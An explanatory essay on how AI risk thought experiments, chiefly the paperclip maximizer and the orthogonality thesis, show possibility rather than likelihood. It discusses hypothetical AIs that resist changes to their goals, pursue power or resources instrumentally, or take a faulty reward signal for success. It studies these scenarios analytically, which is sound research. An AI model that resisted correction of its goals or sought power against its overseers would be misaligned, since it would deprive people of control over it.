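# Possibility and likelihood in AI risk thought experiments

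## How does showing that something is possible differ from showing that it is likely?

Showing that something is possible means showing that it can exist or happen, while showing that it is likely means showing that it probably will, given what people know about the world. For example, a shuffled deck of cards can come out in perfect order, with every suit running from ace to king. This is very unlikely, because 52 cards have about 8 × 10^67 orders and a fair shuffle gives each of them the same chance. A new deck is likely to be in perfect order because manufacturers usually pack the cards that way. Perfect order is possible in both decks, but its likelihood differs because the cards were arranged by different processes.

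The distinction matters in the debate over risks from artificial intelligence because much of that debate relies on imagined cases. The best known is the paperclip maximizer, a highly capable AI whose only final goal, meaning the only thing it wants for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. Some writers use such a case as a possibility demonstration, to show that a dangerous machine can exist. Others offer it, or take it, as support for a likelihood claim, a claim about how probable such a machine is. Critics can make the reverse mistake of treating an unlikely case as impossible.

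Likelihood here mostly means credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Most philosophers who work with credences accept two rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out. The first is that credences in a complete list of rival alternatives must be non-negative and sum to 1. The second is that when evidence arrives, a person should set their credence in every alternative that conflicts with it to 0 and scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. For example, if the credences are 0.5 for rain, 0.2 for snow and 0.3 for a dry day, learning that it will not snow changes them to 0.625 for rain and 0.375 for a dry day. Neither rule determines the starting credences, and philosophers disagree about what does. So showing only that something is possible constrains credence very loosely. At most it rules out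 a credence of exactly 0 (Bayesians dispute even that), and it is as compatible with a credence of 0.99 as with one in a billion.

### Kinds of possibility

"Can" has several senses, which differ in what makes something impossible. *Varieties of Modality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) includes the examples that nothing can travel faster than light, that one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, and that Fred cannot be the killer. A law of nature rules out faster-than-light travel. The trip to New York is impossible only because no plane is fast enough yet. Fred cannot be the killer because the evidence rules him out, which depends on what investigators know rather than on what he was able to do.

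In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann orders such senses of "possible" for new technologies, from the logically possible to the actually real. A shortened version with four levels is enough for AI. The running example will be a superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions this machine alongside the paperclip maximizer in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

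The sand-counter is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. This is the weakest kind of possibility, and reasoning alone can test for it. Few goals fail the test. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives the example of making the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time.

The claim that the laws of physics allow a sand-counter is stronger than the claim that logic allows one. A perpetual motion machine, Nordmann's example, is logically possible but physically impossible. AI theorists can write down formulas for agents that pursue any goal, but the simplest of these agents, as Arbital notes, are larger than the environments they act in. Such a formula proves that the agent is consistent, but nobody could ever run it.

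The claim that somebody could build a thing is stronger than the claim that it breaks no law of nature. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan breaks no law of nature, yet Nordmann counts it as technically impossible because conditions on this planet and human abilities do not allow it. In a footnote, Bostrom limits his thesis to what is logically possible, and adds that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might not be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

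The most demanding of the four claims is that the methods developers use today could produce a sand-counter. Those methods mostly consist of training a large neural network on text and then rewarding it for behavior that people or automatic tests approve. They may not be able to produce every goal that could be built in some way. According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals would stay stable in a powerful AI, for instance because training can properly supervise only goals that concern the system's own sensory data. If so, current methods might be unable to produce a machine whose goal concerns the beach itself rather than its camera feed, even though logic and physics allow such a machine.

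Each rung includes the ones below it, but showing that something reaches a low rung does not show that it reaches a higher one. Even the top rung does not establish likelihood. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once used them, but Nordmann does not call them plausible as public transport today. He also tests the bottom rung by deduction, the middle by intelligible scenarios, and anything to be called "probable" by experience. Armchair reasoning can supply the deduction but little of the experience.

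Epistemic possibility falls outside this ladder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* defines a claim as epistemically possible when some body of information, such as what a person knows, does not rule it out. Unlike the other kinds, epistemic possibility therefore varies between people and over time. Until November 2026, a mathematician could truly say that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function tied to the distribution of prime numbers, might be false. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it together with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Mathematical truths are usually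 held to be necessary, so the falsehood of the hypothesis had never been possible in the mathematical sense, only compatible with what people knew. Conversely, a world in which no human being ever existed is possible, even though everybody has the evidence to rule it out.

The two senses of "possible" are easy to confuse in discussions of AI. "A machine with a harmful goal can exist" is a claim about machines, while "For all anyone knows, the next model will have a harmful goal" is a statement about what we don't know, and it doesn't give a probability. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence on AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), found little ground for extreme confidence either in a large existential risk or in none. That finding counts against probabilities near 0 or 1 but leaves a wide range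 between them.

People can also be wrong about what their evidence leaves open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from Ian Hacking in which the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a careful reading of the same log would have put the wreck at least thirty miles to the south, so Hacking concludes that the mate's statement was false. If he is right, someone has to check the available evidence before claiming that nobody can rule a possibility out.

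### Three claims that sound alike

AI risk arguments draw heavily on two of Bostrom's theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means, such as survival and resources, help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The second thesis is about likelihood, but it concerns many agents across a range of goals and situations, so it doesn't establish whether the particular AI that a company builds will be among them.

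Claims of very different strength are easy to confuse here. To state them exactly, let A be a set of possible AIs. For each AI *a* in A, let h(*a*) be 1 if its goal is harmful and 0 if not, and let p(*a*) be one's credence that *a* is the AI developers will build.

| Claim | Exact form | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: some possible AI has goal G | At least one *a* in A has goal G | A consistent description, a proof or a working example |
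| Majority: most possible AIs have harmful goals | h(*a*) = 1 for more than half of A, by a stated measure | A defined set, and a count or measurement over it |
| Likelihood: the AI that developers build will probably have a harmful goal | The sum of p(*a*) × h(*a*) over all of A is greater than 1/2 | Evidence about design, training, testing and deployment |

A claim that something is possible is more likely to be true when the set of possibilities is large. The Arbital entry gives the example of minds that take a million bits to describe, where a claim that at least one mind has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. This applies to any property, including kindness, as the entry acknowledges. It concludes from orthogonality that people can build a nice AI, but also that they can try and fail, with no guarantee that the AI will correct the mistake. Finding one possible AI that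 is harmful, or even a million, doesn't establish what share of all possible AIs are harmful.

Moving from "some" to "most" therefore requires specifying the set and how to measure it. There are infinitely many possible goals, and "most" has no definite meaning for an infinite set until someone picks a measure. Some published arguments do make claims about "most" goals. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the claim that power is a convergent goal as a claim about the default tendency of agents with most possible final goals, at least if they reason well about means and ends.

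The further step from "most" to "probably" needs the values of p(*a*), and those depend on the selection process: whatever picks the actual AI out of the possible ones. Suppose that A has 1,000 members and 990 of them are harmful. If the selection is blind, the chance of a harmful AI is 0.99. If training and testing steer developers to the ten harmless designs 95% of the time, it is 0.05. Now suppose that only ten of the 1,000 are harmful, but that those ten happen to score best in training and developers pick one of them 95% of the time. Then harm is very likely, although most possible AIs are harmless. So a majority claim is neither enough for a likelihood claim nor necessary for one. (An argument that goes straight from the count to the forecast is a counting argument, and it needs some reason to treat the possibilities as equally probable.)

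A recent mathematical result shows how much can depend on the missing premise. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models a finite world in which humans rate every state between 0 and 1 and consider none of them perfect. Training guarantees that the AI's ratings differ from the human ones in at most a fixed share of states. The paper proves that if this share allows even one state to differ, the AI's ratings can satisfy the guarantee and still be catastrophic, meaning that as the AI becomes better at getting what it rates highly, the value of the outcome to humans falls to the lowest level available. The proof constructs such a case by having the AI rate the state humans like least as 1 and keeping all its other ratings the same as the human ones.

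One thought experiment involves a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans rate the four outcomes at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. An AI that gives the same ratings except for a 1 for the crash is wrong about only a quarter of the outcomes, but it will steer for the crash because it rates that outcome highest.

Cross and colleagues write that an optimistic reader may take them to have shown only that catastrophic ratings exist, and that calculating their probability would require a prior distribution over the ratings that training might produce. The probability depends on which distribution is chosen. Suppose training errors affect exactly one of the four outcomes, each equally often, and give it a random rating between 0 and 1. Only a crash rating above 0.9 is catastrophic, so the chance of a catastrophic rating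 is 1/4 × 1/10, or 1 in 40. If the errors always affect the crash rating, because nobody dares to try out a crash, the chance rises to 1 in 10. The theorem holds in both cases. There is also no obvious distribution to choose. Cross and colleagues consider one that favors simple functions, but point out that the probability of any given function can then be as large or small as one likes, depending on which idealized computer defines "simple".

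Even a well-supported claim about harmful goals would not be enough to forecast disaster. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an AI's goals can diverge from human ones without being catastrophic. Any argument that they will diverge far enough to cause catastrophe needs its own support. The strongest published conclusions also vary in wording more than readers may notice. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. On Nordmann's scale, "plausible" ranks below "probable" and describes an event that should not terribly surprise anybody if it came about.

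### What a thought experiment is for

The same imagined machine can do three jobs, and it may do one of them perfectly while being useless for another.

Showing that an exception is possible can refute a claim that something must be so. Roy Sorensen calls thought experiments that do this "necessity refuters", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996). In a famous example from physics, the second law of thermodynamics, read strictly, forbids heat to pass by itself from a cold body to a hot one. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny creature at a door between two boxes of gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so that the hot box grows hotter. On his theory of heat, such a flow could in principle occur, though with a probability so small that nobody need plan for it. The low probability does not matter to the argument, because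 one possible exception is enough to refute an absolute ban. "Any sufficiently intelligent AI will be good" is also an absolute claim, and Bostrom concludes that people "cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence will necessarily share the values they associate with wisdom. This does not refute the weaker claim that such an AI will *probably* be good.

An exception refutes a guarantee only if it is possible in the sense that the guarantee concerns. If a company guarantees that its own training methods never produce a sand-counter, a critic would have to show that those methods can produce one, not just that a sand-counter can be described without contradiction.

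A second use of thought experiments is to illustrate a mechanism, which Karl Popper called the heuristic use. Isaac Newton imagined a cannon on a mountain firing balls faster and faster, until one falls at the same rate as the ground curves away beneath it, and so circles the earth. This explains how the moon stays in orbit, even though nobody is going to build the cannon. The railway junction similarly shows how an AI can agree with people in almost every case and still aim at the one outcome they most want to avoid. Its value for that purpose does not depend on how often real training goes wrong like this.

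Supporting a forecast is much harder than showing that something is possible. A forecaster has to defend both what happens inside the imagined world and the claim that this world will succeed the present one. Nordmann calls this combination plausibility squared. His example is the statement that in a world where people can read minds, it would be plausible for the police to arrest criminals before the crime. The inference may be excellent, but a forecast based on it also depends on whether people will be able to read minds. The credences in the two parts multiply, so a credence of 0.1 that the imagined conditions will hold and 0.9 that disaster would follow from them contributes only 0.09 to the forecast. Nordmann thinks that foresight exercises cannot settle such judgments and that advisers on technology should mostly avoid them. That seems too strict for AI, where developers and governments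 must act on some view of what comes next, but his fallback advice, to flag every assumption about the imagined world, is easy to follow. He also objects to the attitude that what can be done will be done, because it treats technical possibility as near-certainty.

Critics should also be clear about whether they are disputing that a scenario is possible or that it is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. If that means that evolution or training seldom produces minds with such a separation, it is a good kind of objection to a forecast, but it doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim that such minds are possible "in principle". To refute that claim, known as the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that no such mind can exist.

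## What does the paperclip maximizer case establish?

If a paperclip maximizer is possible, then a sufficiently intelligent AI won't necessarily notice that its goal is silly or wrong and drop it. By itself, the case establishes only this. It doesn't show how likely such a machine is, and the philosopher who introduced it gave no estimate. Most of the debate has been about whether the machine is possible, because nobody has built one and people disagree about whether imagining it is enough to show that it is possible.

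### From an example to a thesis

Bostrom (2003) used the example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for different purposes. Superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and the example first appears in a list of ways it would differ from other technologies. One entry on the list is that artificial minds need not have human motives. Bostrom illustrates this with two machines. The first has serving humanity as its highest goal and has no wish to free itself. The second wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and would resist any attempt to change that goal. He calls the second machine "perfectly possible". The example is not especially gloomy here, since motives unlike ours could include kinder ones as well as stranger ones.

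Later in the essay, Bostrom presents the paperclip maximizer as the result of an accident. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and it starts turning the earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. The example illustrates a mechanism, and Bostrom writes only that a mistake "could" have this result. At the time, he recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because he expected it to help people survive other dangers, such as the use of nanotechnology in war. He is unlikely to have recommended this if he thought the paperclip outcome was nearly certain.

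The paperclip goal is also deliberately unrealistic. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a wiki entry, explains that the goal suits a thought experiment because people are very unlikely to implement it and because making paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, stirs no strong feelings. People who use the example therefore agree with critics who point out that no company would want such a machine.

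Nine years after the essay, Bostrom turned the example into the orthogonality thesis. He begins by warning against reading human traits into machines, using an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old pulp magazine covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumed that a giant insect would find a human attractive. An alien that evolved might care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose only goal is to count sand or make paperclips.

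Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which leaves out any judgment about which ends are worth having. He applies this definition to an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an imaginary man who cares about his own pleasure and pain except on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his suffering to fall on Tuesdays, and the thesis depends only on that kind of brilliance.

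The definition does not dispose of the worry that intelligence brings beliefs and that some beliefs bring motives with them. A very intelligent machine might come to believe that paperclips are worthless, and the belief might change what it wants. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, held that beliefs alone cannot move anybody to act, since action also takes a desire. If he was right, the worry goes away. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but offers three ways to manage without it:

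- Beliefs can motivate, but the machine has standing desires strong enough to override them.
- High intelligence does not require the particular beliefs that motivate.
- Somebody builds an optimizing system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

Because the thesis concerns what is possible, any one of these would do, as long as it is a real possibility itself.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His footnote limits the thesis to logical possibility, so the thesis is not evidence that a paperclip maximizer would be easy to make. In the main text, he does write that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to create than human-like values. This may be true, but it is a claim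 about engineering and needs separate support. To predict a machine's goals, he suggests looking at the intentions and competence of its designers, at whatever it inherits if people copy it from a human brain, and at the means that help with almost any goal.

### How much the thesis claims

Stuart Armstrong published a longer defense in 2013, *General Purpose Intelligence*, which he begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy for an agent to function with, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted thesis, that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final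 goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

He then separates agents that can exist in theory from agents that people could build. He writes that his arguments make the thesis more likely for the second group but do not prove it. For that group, he makes only the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible goals extremely little.

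One of Armstrong's arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose an engineer connects it to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The human-level AI thinks of possible actions, asks the oracle what each would lead to, and takes the one that would yield the most paperclips. The pair then behaves like a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who calls such a maximizer impossible has to explain which part of the system nobody could build. The argument isn't conclusive, because the pair may be only as inventive as the questions the human-level AI thinks to ask. It also assumes that a human-level AI could want paperclips. In support of this, Armstrong notes that people pursue very odd aims with full competence when an employer pays them or a gunman threatens them, and he suggests that a programmer could combine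 the gunman and the victim in one system.

Armstrong also distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis for the superintelligences that people might design. "Convergence" is the view that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds this very unlikely, since designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to stop their machines from developing moral ones, and convergence requires all of these designers to fail. "Incompleteness" is the view that large categories of goals are impossible for them. He argues against this too, but admits that it is more plausible. He thinks the thesis's relevance for AI designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

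Arbital divides the thesis differently, into a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that at least one possible agent makes paperclips for their own sake, because making paperclips is a problem that a mind can solve. The strong form adds that this agent need not be more complicated, less efficient or worse at understanding itself than agents with other goals. To make the strong form plausible, Arbital describes aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People could work out how to make many paperclips without special difficulty, while still meeting needs such as eating. A machine that wanted paperclips without the money would face the same planning problem. Even so, the thesis is only that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal. It can fail for a particular design or method of construction, and it does not imply that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated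 in the AIs people build.

A single highly intelligent agent that keeps a silly or harmful goal, such as making paperclips, would refute the guarantee that *every* agent above some level of intelligence rejects such goals. The orthogonality thesis is that for more or less *every* goal there is at least one highly intelligent agent that has it. One paperclip maximizer would not prove this, because highly intelligent agents might still be unable to have other goals. So the case can defeat the guarantee even if the thesis has large exceptions. Christiano, commenting below the Arbital entry, considers "human values" a much likelier exception than paperclips. If human values are an exception, the thesis fails, but its failure gives no reason to worry less about AI.

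### Does imagining the machine show that it is possible?

Being able to conceive of an AI easily does not settle whether it is possible, because people seem able to conceive of impossible things. Much of the recent debate starts from the philosopher Stephen Yablo's 1993 account, on which conceiving of something means imagining a situation that one takes to make it true. This requires more than failing to notice a contradiction. Until the proof of November 2026, nobody had noticed a contradiction in the idea that the Riemann hypothesis is false. But someone who pictured mathematicians announcing a counterexample had imagined only a world with evidence against the hypothesis, not one in which it was false.

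A scene can seem clear and still contain a contradiction. In a puzzle that goes back to José Benardete in 1964, you are alive just before noon and face infinitely many grim reapers. One will kill you at 1:00 if you are still alive, another at 12:30, another at 12:15, and so on, halving the time after noon with each reaper. Nothing else can kill you. Each reaper is easy to imagine, but the whole scene is impossible. You cannot survive past noon, because some reaper would already have killed you, and no reaper can be the one who kills you, because others would have acted earlier. Critics of the paperclip maximizer suspect a similar problem. They grant that an agent can be very intelligent and that an agent can want only paperclips, but doubt that one agent can be both.

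Picturing factories spreading over the planet does not answer them, because the same picture fits a mindless machine, or an intelligent one that makes paperclips to please its owner. One has to imagine instead a machine that understands what people value and can examine its own goal, but still finds no reason to change it.

Peter van Inwagen argued in 1998 that people should trust such exercises much less than philosophers do. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains that he accepts that people know many possibility claims close to daily life and science. He denies that they can know, or even reasonably believe, claims remote from ordinary experience, such as that a soul could exist without a body. He compares judging possibility to judging distance by eye, which works in daily life but misled people about the sun and stars until astronomers reasoned their way to better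 figures. His best-known example is transparent iron. Philosophers who think they can conceive of it "are fooling themselves" (quoted in Visser 2019). They can easily picture a clear bar and call it iron, but the picture leaves out the atomic structure that would have to let light through while the bar remained iron.

A superintelligence is at least as remote from daily life as transparent iron, so by van Inwagen's standard, picturing a paperclip maximizer does not show that one is possible. The standard applies equally to critics who find it obvious, from reflection alone, that no such machine could exist.

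Hartl (2016), in *Modal scepticism*, defends a milder position. He argues that both Yablo's kind of conceiving and careful analogies are reliable guides to possibility unless there is a specific reason for doubt, and that the justification they give comes in degrees. This position seems to fit the paperclip maximizer better. The people whom aliens pay for paperclips are a familiar analogy, since employees do successfully pursue aims that mean nothing to them. The analogy is imperfect because employees keep their own final goals and can resign. Still, it gives some support to the possibility of a paperclip maximizer, more than a picture of factories does and less than a working design would.

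### What a construction adds

A specification can supply the details that imagination skips. The formulas that Arbital cites for agents with unlimited computing power do this. In its simplest form, such an agent follows the policy

π* = arg max over π of Σ_w P(w | π) × U(w)

Here π is a policy, P(w | π) is the probability that the world turns out as w if the agent follows π, and U(w) is the number of paperclips in w. The agent calculates the expected number of paperclips for every policy and chooses the policy with the highest. For example, a policy with an even chance of producing 100 paperclips or none has an expected value of 50, so the agent would prefer a policy that is certain to produce 60. To get an agent that maximizes the number of happy people, one only needs to change U, and the predictions and the search stay the same. The calculation doesn't consider whether paperclips are worth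 making, so no argument about their worth could change its result, and the guarantee is false for agents of this kind.

Armstrong relies on a more exact formula, AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed as the theoretically best agent for maximizing a reward signal. No computer can run AIXI exactly, although weaker versions are computable. AIXI is also a flawed example of a paperclip maximizer because, according to Arbital, the computable version can only have goals that are functions of its own sensory data. If its reward came from a paperclip counter, a broken counter that always showed a high number would reward it as much as real paperclips would. AIXI is therefore a better demonstration of a superintelligence without morals than of one whose goal is to make paperclips.

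Armstrong moves from unlimited agents to ones that could fit inside the universe by imagining an unlimited agent that designs a limited one to pursue its goal. If the unlimited agent can succeed, then an efficient real-world paperclip maximizer can exist, even though its designer cannot. Someone who denies that such a maximizer can exist will answer that the designer must fail. Armstrong replies that this denial is an extraordinarily strong claim. It implies that a highly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would also fail, and that no training or evolution could ever produce the machine. These implications make the denial hard to accept, but they don't show that it is false.

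The simplest formulas also describe agents that cannot examine or rewrite themselves, so self-reflection might still rule out some goals. Theorists have since specified agents that do reflect on themselves and keep their goals. Arbital reports that, as of early 2017, the best of these designs needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. The doubly exponential function 2^(2^n), for example, rises from 16 when n is 2 to about 10^308 when n is 10. None of these designs restricts the goal, so the entry argues that a critic would have to hold that engineers can make such a design efficient if it protects all thinking beings, but not if it makes paperclips. That is a reasonable demand on somebody who calls the maximizer impossible, but somebody who is merely unsure can reply that theorists had not yet made the designs efficient for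 any goal.

How efficient the machine has to be is open to dispute. In the comments below the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky proposes that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. He is 99% confident that it is true. Christiano thinks 99% is way too high even if 50% efficiency were enough, though he would call that weaker thesis "very likely". Both are estimating the probability that such a machine is possible, not the probability that somebody will build one. The second probability also depends on such things as how goals and abilities develop together during training, a point that the researcher Ben Garfinkel has emphasized.

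### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, grant that an agent could have superhuman skill at reaching given goals, and that those goals could be anything. They object to how others use the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, to argue for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. As they reconstruct it, the standard argument combines this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think the premise about control concerns general intelligence, meaning the abilities humans have but to a greater degree, while the thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a supplied goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

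Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. A general intelligence can step back from its task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that a pleasant afternoon matters more than winning, and let the child win. They ask why a general superintelligence would not also step back from making paperclips. A purely instrumental chess program has no information about anything beyond the board and threatens nobody. It would become dangerous only if it understood more of the world, for instance that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such machines assume it could realize that it could win by bribing its opponent or killing all humans, but never that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find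 this distinction arbitrary.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that nobody needs to draw such a line. The Go machine can consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it may not accept them all. One example is the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to the machine, then the thought is false in that sense, and intelligence helps an agent avoid believing falsehoods. If "better" means something else, such as breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments, the machine can accept the thought without caring about it.

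Müller and Cannon asked whether superintelligent agents would be unable to reflect on their goals, would not bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the change. Häggström rejects the first possibility, because an agent that could not reflect would not be superintelligent, and the last, because a goal is what an agent acts toward. He is unsure how often such an agent would reflect. His argument depends on the claim that it would rarely revise its goals. A machine needs a standard to compare two goals, and until a paperclip maximizer changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. If it considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, it works out which goal would lead to more paperclips, and nearly always keeps the one it has.

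Häggström describes an exception to the paperclip maximizer's reluctance to change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. It promises a lasting heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine complies. The machine then changes its goal because it expects more paperclips that way. Reluctance to change goals would also protect good ones, and Bostrom had used this point in 2003 to argue that a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately give up its friendliness.

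This reply works as a defense of a possibility, at least if such fixed final goals can exist at all. It describes, without evident contradiction, a machine that can reflect and still keeps its goal. Müller and Cannon's evidence is that humans sometimes revise their goals, which shows that general intelligence allows revision but not that it requires it. Even their chess example fits Häggström's picture, since the adult who lets the child win presumably cared about the child before the game began. Their objection is stronger against a forecast, because a model with one fixed goal may describe the general AIs that people build badly if those AIs resemble humans in having many loosely held goals.

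### Would a good enough reasoner find moral truth?

Häggström concedes that part of his defense is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not work out that protecting ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. But this answer assumes that a superintelligence can have such a fixed final goal, which some moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, would dispute.

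Häggström points out that moral truth would stop the machine only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it is compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers contest every part of it. A person's credence in the combination cannot be higher than their credence in its least credible part, and will usually be lower. Someone who gives each part a credence of 0.5 and treats the three as independent should give the combination a credence of 0.125.

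Bostrom replies to the realist that the thesis could hold even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because a machine might be superb at planning yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. A realist may respond that a mind that cannot grasp a whole class of truths should not be called superintelligent. Arbital treats this as a dispute about a word. A machine that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, is no less powerful if we decline to call it intelligent. The important question is whether ignoring morality would make a machine less capable.

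A skeptic could object that if the sheer number of possible minds shows that some brilliant mind wants only paperclips, it also shows that some brilliant mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts this comparison for the argument from numbers, which it concludes supports only an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 may exist, but they would probably be bad at whatever they tried to do, because their predictions would be wrong. The comparison fails for the argument from planning. A machine needs correct sums to predict how many paperclips a factory will produce, but it needs no opinion on whether paperclips are good. It may need to predict what people will call wrong, but it can do that without agreeing with them. So a realist who wants to rule out the paperclip maximizer has to show not only that moral truths exist, but also that a planner who ignores them will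 plan worse, or that no mind able to plan so well could ignore them. Nothing in Müller and Cannon's paper or in Häggström's reply establishes either.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one could think of an AI's goal as moving through a space of goals until it settles. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere, while according to the Tall Order, it could settle only on the goal that true morality prescribes. Between these extremes, there might be a handful of goals on which it could settle. Designers then could not choose a goal freely, but they could try to start the AI near a good one.

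Even if the Tall Order holds, humans might not survive. Häggström notes, following a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that if the true morality counts only pleasure and suffering, a perfectly moral machine might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure. He doubts that the Tall Order holds but cannot exclude it, so he gives it a probability strictly between 0 and 1. He concludes that the existential risk from superintelligent AI is not zero, which would be true even if the risk were one in a billion. His own estimate is far higher, about 10% over the next hundred years, and he bases it on reasons he gives in a separate book.

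## When should learning that something is possible change how likely you think it is?

Learning that something is possible should raise how likely you think it is only to the extent that you doubted it was possible. Someone who was already sure it was possible learns nothing new from a demonstration, however vivid.

### The basic calculation

Let *n* be a person's credence in the guarantee claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI will have good goals. Let *h* be their credence that the AI developers build will have harmful goals if there is no such guarantee. Harmful goals are ruled out if the guarantee holds, so

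P(harmful goals) = n × 0 + (1 − n) × h = (1 − n) × h

Suppose that a possibility demonstration succeeds, for instance because nobody can find a fault in the case of the paperclip maximizer. The guarantee is then false, *n* falls to 0, and the chance of harmful goals becomes *h*. The increase is n × h. With *h* fixed at 0.2, it varies a great deal between people:

| Credence in the guarantee (n) | Chance of harmful goals before | Chance afterwards | Increase |
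|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.20 | tenfold |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | twofold |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 | about 5% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |

This is the usual rule for learning from evidence. The person in the top row starts with credences of 0.9 in the guarantee, 0.02 in "no guarantee, harmful goals" and 0.08 in "no guarantee, good goals anyway". The demonstration rules out the guarantee. The other two credences total 0.10, so both grow tenfold, to 0.20 and 0.80, to make the total 1. Because they grow by the same factor, the odds between them stay at 1 to 4.

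A person whose estimate has just risen tenfold will probably feel that they have met strong evidence of danger. They have, relative to what they believed before, but their new estimate is *h*, which the demonstration didn't supply. If their *h* had been 0.001, the same demonstration would have raised their estimate from 0.0001 to 0.001, also a tenfold rise.

Some people have had a high *n*. Yudkowsky, for example, at first dismissed research on aligning AI because he thought moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, so a smart enough machine would do good. The paperclip maximizer should greatly change how likely someone with that view thinks it is that a machine will have terrible goals. It should have little effect on a skeptic who agrees that a brilliant machine could have such goals but expects engineers to avoid them without much trouble. This skeptic has an *n* near 0 and a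 small *h*, so hearing about paperclips again gives them no reason to change their estimate.

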